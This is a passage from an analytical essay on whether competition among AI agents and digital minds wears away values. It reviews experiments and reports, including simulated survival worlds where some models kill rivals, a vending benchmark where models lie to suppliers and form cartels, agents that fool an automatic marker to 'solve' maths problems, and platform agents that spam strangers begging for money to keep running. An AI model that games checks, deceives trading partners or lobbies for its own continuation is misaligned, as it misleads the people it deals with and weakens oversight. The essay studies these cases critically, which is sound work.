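Researchers have watched competition remove abilities from systems much simpler than a digital mind. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and two colleagues put the RNA of a virus into a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. In nature this virus has to infect a bacterium, so its RNA carries instructions for making a protective coat and part of the copying enzyme, neither of which it needed in the tube. The researchers let the molecules copy themselves for a few minutes, moved a small sample to a fresh tube and repeated this 74 times, shortening the copying time as they went. Molecules that finished early left the most copies. By the end the RNA had lost 83% of its length and copied itself much faster, but it could no longer infect anything.

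This is one of the clearest cases of competition removing whatever does not help. But the lost instructions had become useless only because the researchers supplied the enzyme. Similarly, Bostrom's emulations that rent a language module can do without their own language ability only while somebody else provides it.

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray tried something similar with software. His system, Tierra, started with an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Programs took turns on the processor, random errors altered some of them, and when memory filled up, a routine deleted mainly the oldest ones. Shorter programs took less time to copy, so programs shrank. Some, only 45 instructions long, had lost the copying routine and used a neighbour's. These parasites could not take over completely, because they needed hosts. Some hosts became resistant, and others evolved to capture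 the parasites' processor time. Later, programs evolved that could copy themselves only in one another's company, and so did cheats that exploited them.

Tierra therefore partly supports Millidge's view that competition creates variety. The outcome also depended on the rules, since short programs lost their advantage if Ray gave longer ones more processor time. Neither RNA nor an 80-instruction program wants anything, so neither experiment could show a value disappearing.

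### Language models that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a simulated world where agents die if they run out of energy. The world resembles Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move one square, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce, and gains 50 from a food source. Agents can also send messages, give energy away, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions describe these rules but do not set survival or anything else as a goal.

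The researchers first tested reproduction with plenty of food and with sharing and attacking switched off. GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without encouragement, and their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps. Most reproduced almost as soon as they had 150 units of energy, though a sizeable minority saved more first. The researchers used only this small model because running a rapidly growing population of larger ones would have been too expensive. Hanson's wage argument depends on at least some minds copying themselves when they can, and these agents did. But they gave up very little to do it, since energy had few other uses in their world.

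Behaviour varied more once the agents could share and attack, with the population capped at 60. Over 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and rarely shared. Once the GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and no room for more offspring, they mostly stayed where they were. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, which used twice as much energy as staying still. This was the closest any agents in the study came to using surplus energy for something other than survival, although they may just have been bad at detecting that they had enough.

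In the scarcity test, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In a separate test, they told an agent to collect treasure and warned it that the only route crossed poison that would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Shared energy | Attacked when the prompt mentioned a game | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
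| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Killing the other agent only delays starvation unless help arrives from outside. Two agents that stay still last about 20 steps each. If one kills the other immediately, it lasts about 40.

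Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of them, and its true attack rate could be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The paper also concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials.

GPT-4o attacked in five trials, but in only one when an added sentence called the agent a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami think this shows that the original attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than game-playing. I would expect a genuine instinct to persist despite the added sentence, and a change this large would happen by chance about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

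The prompt also contained plenty of cues for a survival story, including each agent's age in steps survived, the names of its descendants and a request for its thoughts and feelings.

The poison test is similarly ambiguous. When the route was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed every time, so the danger clearly deterred several of them. But an agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure had no reason to set out, even if it cared only about the treasure.

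### Training on whatever wins

Scarcity changed these agents' behaviour but not the underlying models. Training does change the model, so it is closer to the editing that Alexander feared. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which borrows his term for the problem, tested what happens when a model learns from its own competitive successes.

The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about news events. For each product, candidate or event, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the message the majority chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.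 The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

Another model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about new products, candidates and events for misconduct. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Success against its untrained self | Misconduct measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
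| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouraged harmful behaviour more in the social media posts. Some of the falsehoods were small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no material, and one post changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

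The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look neater than it was because they combine results from different models and methods. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama under text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen under the simpler method. Large percentage rises can also come from very low starting points. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

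Dishonesty did not always help the models win. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, but its success against its untrained version barely changed. On social media, Llama won more often while spreading less disinformation. Some of the change in behaviour may therefore come from the training itself rather than from competition. Training a third set of models on randomly chosen messages would help to separate these two effects.

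People also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But neither the people nor the simulated customers ever received the product. A real customer whose silicone case turned out to be plastic could return it and shop elsewhere. The sellers in this experiment had no repeat business to lose, like translators who will never meet their partners again.

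The experiment gives modest support to the claim that competition can weaken a value, in this case honesty, even when nobody wants that to happen. It covered only one round of training, so El and Zou's results don't show whether misrepresentation would keep rising. If every round raised Llama's rate by another 14%, it would reach about 8.5% after ten rounds.

### Bidding for work

Agents can have more to lose from dishonest or careless work when they have a reputation. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a freelance market where, in each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Nobody can observe skills directly, but everyone can see each agent's reputation, which depends on its past work. The platform uses a formula that weighs reputation against price, and cutting a bid by a quarter improves an agent's chances as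 much as having a reputation about a fifth better.

Eight language models and two agents that followed fixed rules competed for 16 jobs in each of 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. It trained in 3% of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% of rounds and finished with almost the same reputation, but won only 11% of the market.

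When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another, prices kept falling and agents trained less. This fits Hanson's account of many suppliers bidding down the price of their work. It fits less well with the argument about saving first, because training is an investment, and price competition reduced it along with the agents' pay. However, agents trained more when clients paid according to the quality of the work, so, as in Tierra, changing the rules changed what competition rewarded.

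Chiu and colleagues also ran a market of 100 agents that made random choices, to see what happens when one worker can do many jobs at once, as software can. With only one kind of job, a few agents got most of the work, and the Gini coefficient was 0.70. With 64 kinds of job, it fell to 0.24 because different agents could build reputations in different specialities. This is better evidence for Millidge's plankton argument than the plankton are, because it concerns workers.

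Agents in the simulation have no running costs and stay in the market however little they earn in fees. The simulation therefore shows that competition can push prices down, but not what agents would give up to avoid shutting down.

### A year of selling snacks

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a longer contest called Vending-Bench. Each model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs for each model and four Arena games, published in late September:

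| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

On average, the three models made 22% less when they had rivals next door. Some of that may simply be because they shared customers.

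Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old distributor's prices. The models also lied in solo runs, so rivalry can't be the whole explanation. The goal of making as much money as possible may be enough to cause the lying.

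None of the three models fixed prices, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. A cartel can protect competitors' surplus at their customers' expense, but these cartels did not hold together well. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a July round GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The Japanese site TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and waited a week to say so, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3's prices. Agreements to limit competition seem to need more than promises made by email.

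Evidence is mixed on whether agents earn more by behaving badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. But GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, has the highest solo score, an average of $15,515. Its lead over GPT-6 Sol is about the size of the margin of error that Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives for Astra's score, so honesty may not have helped Astra, but it did not prevent it from doing well.

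A bad habit could still spread without being useful if it comes with something buyers want. A year of Vending-Bench costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earns 93% as much. A business that looked only at cost and earnings would choose GPT-6 Sol and get its lying as well. Selection can also remove a good trait in the same way.

High scores in these simulations also don't mean that the models could support themselves. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs come up with their own ideas for real businesses and try to make a profit. All 15 of the businesses listed show a loss.

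### Playing a part

Training on human writing may explain some of this behaviour, as it probably does for Szeider's agents without a task. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that their agents picked up survival strategies that way. A model given a prompt about falling energy and a neighbour it can kill may continue the story as similar stories in its training data do. The same could be true of a model running a business against two competitors.

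Role-play can still do harm, because an agent that plays a dishonest trader with real money cheats real suppliers. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs similarly argues that nobody has established whether models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had reported an unusually low rate of deception for Opus 5 in its own tests days before Andon Labs published its July results. A model's conduct in one setting may be a poor predictor of its conduct in another.

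The distinction matters for whether values last, because a role can change with the prompt. GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking when its prompt included one extra sentence saying that it was in a game. A population that had lost its kinder members to selection would not recover them so easily. Only El and Zou's experiment altered the models themselves, and they could still have gone back to the originals.

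### What the experiments leave out

A proper test of Bostrom's fear would need agents that pass on their differences, resources that run out, and enough generations for small disadvantages to add up. Spiegelman's molecules and Ray's programs had inheritance and many generations, but no values. The Sugarscape agents had offspring and could starve, but every agent in a run used the same model and basic instructions, so there were few inherited differences for selection to act on. El and Zou changed their models through competition, but only once. The freelancers and vending-machine operators did not reproduce.

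In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, agents played a game in which each could give resources to another, and the recipient got twice what the giver gave up. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and new agents based their strategies on the survivors'. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate and ended up with far more resources than groups of GPT-4o agents, though results varied between runs of the same model. This supports Millidge's claim that competition can favour generosity. But the game rewarded generosity, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to behaviour that wasn't rewarded.

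A more direct test would give agents something like music, an action that uses energy and brings no advantage. Suppose agents that took this action left 5% fewer offspring in each generation than agents that didn't, and the two groups began in equal numbers. After ten generations, there would still be 60 agents that made music for every 100 that didn't, and an observer might conclude that music was persisting fairly well. It would take about 90 generations for the ratio to fall to one for every 100.

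## What happened when AI agents had to earn their own running costs?

Researchers paid for the computing in all of those experiments, so an agent could go broke only in the experiment's accounts. On iLands, a commercial platform, each agent has an account that shrinks as it uses computing, and the agent stops running when the account is empty. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), the press release for the platform's opening on 26 July, describes agents that work for people and for themselves, hire one another, keep what they earn and bear their own losses.

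Anyone can create an agent there without programming. The user chooses its name, picture, goals and personality, and the agent runs on a language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. It remembers what it has done and can share information with other agents. It starts with some tokens, the platform's own currency, and every action uses some of them. When the tokens run out, the agent goes dormant, according to Inc. Russia, but its user can buy more. PawLogic calls this state "Deep Rest" and says agents can recover from it.

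### What an agent costs to run

The founder, Kaixin Tang, says 1,000 tokens represent about a dollar of computing. New agents get 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the average agent spends about 230 a day, or 23 cents.

| | Tokens | Value | Days of average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest starting stock | 3,000 | $3 | 13 |
| Largest starting stock | 10,000 | $10 | 43 |
| One $20 sale | 20,000 | $20 | 87 |
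| A year of running | 84,000 | $84 | 365 |

The third row assumes that the agent can spend the whole payment on tokens. An average also hides differences in spending, since an agent that makes videos presumably spends more than one that writes an occasional email.

In a post that people were sharing by 10 September, Tang counted more than 27,000 agents, with 173 in Deep Rest. On 25 September, Nature reported that the platform's founders claimed about 70,000 active agents. Mint (2026) found that iLands displayed a figure of more than 81,000 the same day. Neither of these later counts included the number of dormant agents.

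Fewer than one agent in 150 was dormant at the time of Tang's post, but the rest weren't necessarily covering their own running costs. Many were too new to have used up their starting stock, and others had help. Tang told Nature that people had bought about 80% of the tokens so far, according to newmoney's *Όταν η AI γίνεται επιχειρηματίας*, a Greek account of the report. He has also said that PawLogic covers a lot of the computing cost. Even if agents had earned all of the remaining 20%, that would support only about one agent in five at the present rate of spending.

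Agents also can't support one another through trade. When one hires another, tokens change hands, but both agents use some up in making the deal and doing the work, so new tokens have to come from people. If average spending was still 230 tokens per agent per day on 25 September, 81,000 agents needed about $18,600 a day in total, or roughly 930 customers a day paying $20 each.

### Looking for customers

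The agents looked for those customers by email. More than a dozen wrote to the news site Futurism within six weeks, and *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes their messages as essentially begging. One agent, Yun, wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 from outside the platform and that its listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. It called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture appeared to show a preteen.

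At the average rate, Yun would have used about 6,000 tokens in 26 days, twice the smallest starting stock, so it had probably already received help or been using fewer tokens than most agents.

Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, received over a dozen pitches from AI agents in three days, mostly offering research for around $25 a job. One agent pointed out that his website's error page repeated a myth, then said it did this kind of checking for a living. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith is angry partly because he needs freelance work himself. The agents competing with him can run for a day on 23 cents, far less than he needs to live on.

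Much of what the agents offered was of no use to the people they emailed. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) mentions one agent that watched unsecured surveillance cameras and offered to describe what it saw for a fee, and another that wanted payment for explaining what an AI agent is. Others tried to sell journalists stories about the agents' own failure, including one with the subject line "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying".

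Academics received similar messages. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness and welfare, told Nature that he had received more than 50 in a week. Most asked for a donation or offered paid work. An agent offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, a portrait for $20, saying the money would help it survive. Another asked the statistician Adrian Barnett for his data on possibly fraudulent research papers. It said that it was an AI and promised not to share the data, but he refused because he couldn't tell where the data would end up or who would benefit.

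Not every agent pleaded. Jay, in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, reproduces an iLands pitch for a $20 report on the competitors of his database software, to be delivered in 48 hours. The pitch named the right competitors, included a promise not to pester him and didn't mention survival. Jay couldn't fault the targeting. He complains that personalised emails no longer take the sender a few minutes each, which used to limit how many anyone could send.

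The arithmetic supports him. If an agent spends ten tokens, or one cent, researching and writing each pitch, it breaks even when one recipient in 2,000 makes a $20 purchase. A human freelancer who values an hour at $20 and spends five minutes on each pitch needs one buyer in 12. An agent can therefore cover its running costs even if it annoys a very large number of people for each one it serves.

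### PawLogic's account

Tang publicly apologised to Sebo. He said the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, and that it had added a way to unsubscribe. Koebler confirmed recipients could now block a single agent or all of them. Tang also said PawLogic was considering limits on how many emails agents could send, and ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

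His co-founder, Lijin Chen, told Nature that the company had not expected agents to seek research partners and that she knew of no collaboration that had succeeded. She pointed to spam filters, platform rules and the safeguards in the underlying models, and Tang added that agents can report one another. The company accepts that it cannot guarantee that agents will behave well, especially if users deliberately encourage them not to.

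Outsiders can't check the company's claim that nobody directed the emails, but it is believable. The company had given thousands of agents a shrinking balance, a way to refill it and access to email. Many of them ran on the same few models, so they could easily have come up with similar ideas without any instruction, or picked up the idea from one another's notes. This makes the company's account a weaker defence than it sounds, because its design could produce mass email without anybody asking for it.

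Tang has said that PawLogic didn't invent token scarcity, because electricity and computing cost money. That is true, but somebody pays those costs for every AI agent, and most agents are never told about them. PawLogic chose to make its agents responsible for covering their own costs.

### Agents elsewhere that needed money

Agents with no reported link to iLands have also written to people about money. One asked Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, to pay for its continued existence because he had "thought carefully about AI welfare economics". The New York Times reported the request, and Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario* relays it alongside two cases in which agents wrote to researchers about consciousness without asking for money.

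The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published a message from an agent called Tenner. According to the message, Tenner had a server, a limited computing budget, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10. It was not allowed to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asked. Anti-bot tests kept it off websites, and payment services took days to release money. The only job that would have paid in time offered a $10.50 prize but required a $13.27 stake. Tenner was therefore like a digital worker that earns only its running costs, with too little to invest when an opportunity came up.

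Tenner had less time than the average agent on iLands, yet it asked Schneier for nothing and offered him its findings free. A shortage of money evidently doesn't always lead to begging, and an agent's instructions may matter as much as its balance. A person may also have written the message. Schneier acknowledged this when a reader suggested it, though he thought the text read like AI writing.

Another of his readers described an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry in which an AI agent ran a business selling novelty mugs. According to the reader, the agent sent unsolicited emails to around 200 recipients after being told it would be shut down unless it made a sale.

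### Why this is not a Malthusian economy

The iLands case is good evidence that building a need for income into agents changes what they do. An agent with no balance to refill would have no reason to ask a stranger for $20 to keep running. The case is much weaker evidence about whether competition would eliminate everything that doesn't earn money.

The number of agents on iLands roughly tripled while the agents complained that nobody would hire them. The growth came from people who wanted to create agents and were willing to pay for their upkeep, not from high earnings, which drive population growth in a Malthusian economy. In this respect the agents are more like pets than workers, since the number of pets depends on how many people want and can afford them.

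Prices don't fit Hanson's wage argument either, since they seem to have stayed far above running costs. Two days of average spending is 46 cents, but the agent that wrote to Jay offered its two-day report for $20, and most of the reported offers were between $20 and $25. A report may use far more tokens than an ordinary day does, but more likely there were too few buyers for undercutting to be worthwhile.

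Selection is also mostly missing. Nobody has reported that successful agents get copied or that unsuccessful ones disappear for good, and a dormant agent can come back when its user pays. Good tactics might still spread if agents pass them on in their notes or if users imitate a profitable profile. A plea for survival could become common this way without any agent reproducing, but the published figures don't show whether any tactic has worked well enough to be worth imitating.

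Subsidies also leave room for activities that bring in no money. Some of the messages to Sebo contained only questions, such as what having a body means for AI. TecnoAndroid's *iLands* describes an agent called Ren that writes short, intimate pieces about real places. Each activity uses up tokens, much as an hour of music used up the digital musician's hardware. These activities might equally be a way to start a conversation that leads to a sale, or a hobby that a user wrote into the agent's profile. Either way, they can continue for as long as the user likes having an agent that does them.

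### Whether the agents want to survive

An agent that talks about survival may just be describing its situation as persuasively as it can. The platform tells agents that they have a limited budget, and users give them names and personalities, so the agents may be playing a role, as GPT-4o may have been in the Sugarscape-style study.

The agents' behaviour gives another reason for doubt. By Yun's account, every action used up some of its tokens. If so, an agent that cared only about lasting as long as possible would do very little, and would probably stop sending pitches after 26 days without an order, but Yun kept going. A person who wanted to live might also keep looking for work, but people get hungry whether or not they send out applications. An agent on iLands may be able to last without acting, unless the platform makes it act at regular intervals.

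The evidence would be stronger if an agent gave up something else to keep running, such as a project its user had asked for, even though nobody had described an empty account as a kind of death. That would still show only a preference in Shulman and Bostrom's thin sense, not that the agent felt anything.

Walsh told Nature that the pursuit of tokens might lead agents to act against human values. An agent could do that whether it feared dormancy or was only playing a character who did.

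### What would make it a real test

For each agent, PawLogic could publish how many tokens came from the starting grant, the user, the company, other agents and outside customers, and how many were spent on paid work, looking for work and everything else. It presumably has much of this information already. Agents that had never received a top-up would be the most informative. If they gave up their unpaid activities as their balances fell, while subsidised agents carried on, that would suggest scarcity was the cause.

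That would not be proof, because users who pay for top-ups may also design different agents. To rule this out, PawLogic could create 1,000 agents with the same model and instructions, give half 3,000 tokens and half 300,000, and allow no top-ups. The half with 300,000 could run for more than three years at the average rate, so any early difference in how many strangers the two halves emailed would be due to their balances.

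Testing Bostrom's fear would also require making dormancy permanent and letting agents spend their earnings on copies of themselves. If a copy cost 3,000 tokens, the smallest starting stock, one $20 sale would pay for six. An agent that spent a tenth of its tokens on music would use about 8,400 a year, enough for nearly three copies.

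## What arrangements could stop competition from using up the surplus?

If agents on iLands could buy copies of themselves, PawLogic could still protect the ones that made music by capping the number of copies or charging for them. Nobody has that kind of control over the whole world. Assadi argues that any of three conditions could in principle prevent a future that almost no one would have chosen. A world government could ban profitable but harmful practices. Strong coordination could let many governments agree on such bans. A strong defence advantage would let each community ignore its rivals.

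If competition always leads somewhere unchosen when all three are missing, the chance of such a future has a lower bound:

P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence advantage, given neither)

Assadi leaves readers to supply their own probabilities. Suppose someone thinks a world government is 50% likely, strong coordination is 40% likely without one, and a strong defence advantage is 50% likely without either. The chance of getting none of the three is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. To get below 1%, they would need to think each condition about 79% likely, even after the others had failed. That is a high probability, because a world that could not form a government might also be bad at keeping treaties.

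The bound is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Patell's two rival states maintained their citizens' welfare without any of these conditions, and Millidge thinks unchecked competition might produce values we would welcome. The formula gives a minimum because a world government might exist and still do nothing about competition.

### A world government

A world government with a monopoly on legitimate force could stop people from doing things that would otherwise help them compete. Assadi sees some reason to expect one because smaller groups have tended to form larger ones. Single cells were followed by animals and then animal societies, and hunter-gatherer bands were followed by cities, empires and a global economy with one or a few superpowers. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, so there has always been competition.

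Countries might voluntarily hand over power to a global body, but most existing global bodies can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it thinks are building weapons.

Conquest is the other route. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. If that country grew by 25% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, this would take about 24 years, which would give rivals a long time to copy its technology or attack it. A much poorer country can also deter a rich one. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

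A world government would also have to last. Even a million years of rule would cover only a small part of the time the Earth has left to support life.

### Changing what pays

Bostrom considers two ways of protecting eudaemonic agents such as the musician. The first is to prevent fitness-maximisers from ever arising. He calls this a non-starter because some people would already choose to become fitness-maximisers if they could. Keeping new ones out might require banning all experimentation and self-improvement.

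He prefers to change which types of agent do well. A ban on outsourcing mental work would be simple but wasteful, since outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get something done. A tax on outsourcing, combined with a subsidy for eudaemonic minds, would still allow outsourcing where it brought the greatest benefit. Nobody would have to plan the whole economy, and fitness-maximisers that did useful work and threatened no one could continue.

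A subsidy that stops musicians' share of the economy from shrinking could be fairly cheap. Suppose a musician and its neighbour each own half of an economy's shares, which return 5% a year. The neighbour reinvests all its returns, but the musician spends a tenth of its own on music, so the musician's holding grows by only 4.5%. A 5% tax on the neighbour's returns, paid to the musician and reinvested, makes both holdings grow by 4.75%. If musicians own 1% of the shares, a 0.1% tax on everyone else's returns keeps them at 1%.

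Bostrom thinks only a singleton could keep such a policy going, because a country that adopted it alone would fall behind rivals that didn't. The example suggests that how fast it would fall behind depends on how much it tries to protect. If musicians held half its wealth, the country would take about 1,900 years to shrink to a hundredth the size of a rival that grew by the full 5% a year. If they held 1%, it would take nearly 100,000 years. In a fast digital economy where the same returns arrived every day instead of every year, the country with half its wealth held by musicians would reach that point in about five years.

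Limits on copying are even harder for countries to maintain alone. Suppose countries with 99% of all digital minds stop copying them, while the rest double their numbers every month. The countries that keep copying will have a majority within seven months if they can get enough hardware. The other countries could perhaps prevent this by withholding hardware, if they controlled the factories that make it.

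A singleton could be something other than a government. Bostrom's examples include a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, and a widely shared moral code that included its own means of enforcement. To govern distant colonies, a singleton could build a desire to obey its basic laws into every coloniser and require each coloniser to do the same for its offspring. It could also delay settling space until it knew how to do this reliably.

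### Limits on copying

A basic income for digital minds shows why some limit is hard to avoid. Suppose every mind is owed 18 credits a day, the digital musician's running cost, and a fund can pay out a million credits a day. That supports about 55,600 minds. If one mind and its copies double in number every month, they will exceed that total after 16 months and pass a billion after 30. A fund a thousand times larger would last only ten months longer. If the original fund grew tenfold every year, it would still fall short in the 22nd month.

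Shulman and Bostrom point out that if humans and digital minds received equal payments, the payments would become too small for humans to live on well before the money ran out, while digital minds could still live on them. Sharing the money according to how much good it did would be no better for humans, because digital minds can live much more cheaply.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Countries would presumably restrict it, since otherwise a few enthusiasts could bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas, or a bond that parents must post to cover a child's needs. They also suggest that someone who makes copies of themselves might have to share a single vote with the copies. Income could be shared in the same way.

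| Rule | How it protects the fund | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A quota on copies | The total never exceeds what the fund can support | Minds that want a copy but can't get a permit |
| A duty to endow each copy | Each copy arrives with its own income | Minds that can't afford the endowment |
| One income for each family of copies | The family receives 18 credits a day, whatever its size | The copies, which each get a smaller share |

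A quota works only if someone decides who gets the permits. If the state auctions them, the minds that earn most and spend least on themselves will tend to win, so selection for those traits will continue under the cap. A lottery would avoid this as long as winners couldn't sell their permits. Anyone who thinks creating happy minds is good would also count the copies the quota prevented as a loss.

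At a 5% return, an endowment that pays 18 credits a day forever costs 131,400 credits. If returns fell to 1% as growth slowed, it would cost 657,000. An investor could still fund the endowment in exchange for the copy's wages, leaving the copy alive but with no free time, so the law would also have to limit such debts. If the same duty applied to humans, someone who needs $20,000 a year would need an endowment of $400,000 at a 5% return, which most parents couldn't provide for a child.

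Sharing one income among copies leaves less for minds that had no say in the copying. After a single copying, each mind in the family has nine credits a day and must earn the other nine. After ten doublings, 1,024 minds share the same 18 credits. A thief who ran stolen copies could impoverish the original this way. Families would also have a reason to edit their copies slightly and claim that each was a new person with its own income.

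None of the three is obviously fair, but a quota that allowed each mind one copy every 20 years would come closest to treating everyone alike. It would hardly affect humans and would restrict only minds that copy themselves quickly. It would delay the problem rather than solve it, since a mind whose lineage doubled every 20 years would still have over a billion descendants after 600 years.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman accept that protecting digital minds would mean monitoring what happens inside privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its own memory of everything else. The idea is attractive, but people would have to trust whoever defined what counts as a crime.

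### Agreements without a world government

Groups sometimes manage a shared resource without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best fishing. They enforced the rules themselves. Assadi uses this example, along with the worldwide campaign against the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, to show that competitors can restrain themselves.

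In Alanya, a fisher who turned up at the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was. A recent experiment with AI agents had no such check. Clark describes in *Import AI 472* how Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. After about an hour, one agent found a way to fool the automatic marker. Within 27 minutes, agents had used the trick to "solve" all 34 remaining problems. Nine agents cheated readily, and five more held back at first but gave in to competitive pressure. Twenty-four protested, reported the fault or refused to take part, but they couldn't stop this small minority because they had no way to remove false proofs or punish anyone, and nobody was watching the complaints channel.

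Better technology might help states reach agreements and keep them. Assadi discusses two obstacles that affect even perfectly rational states. Each state may know things about its own strength that others don't, and may be unable to share them safely. For instance, proving that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack could show an enemy how to destroy them. States also can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed land accordingly. The stronger country now has more land, and nothing stops it from demanding the rest.

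Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke the agreement. They might also build a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces an agreement on both sides, but they would find it hard to trust a machine that a rival helped to build. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking code for checking whether an object was a nuclear warhead, as inspectors might do under a disarmament treaty. The winning program passed its tests but could later accept objects containing very little nuclear material, which would let a country pretend to have dismantled weapons it still had.

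Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less skilled side design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, so that neither could hide a trick from the other. This fails if the less skilled side can't build a good enough bot. Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid these problems by showing one another their code, but Assadi doubts that the code would reveal much if the AIs resembled today's neural networks, which are nearly as hard to understand as a brain.

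Growing wealth may also make agreement easier, because those who already have plenty gain less from taking more. This depends on their wants being limited, as human wants mostly are. A fitness-maximiser, which wants as many copies of itself as possible, never has enough, so wealth would not make it any easier to bargain with.

### Markets with a border

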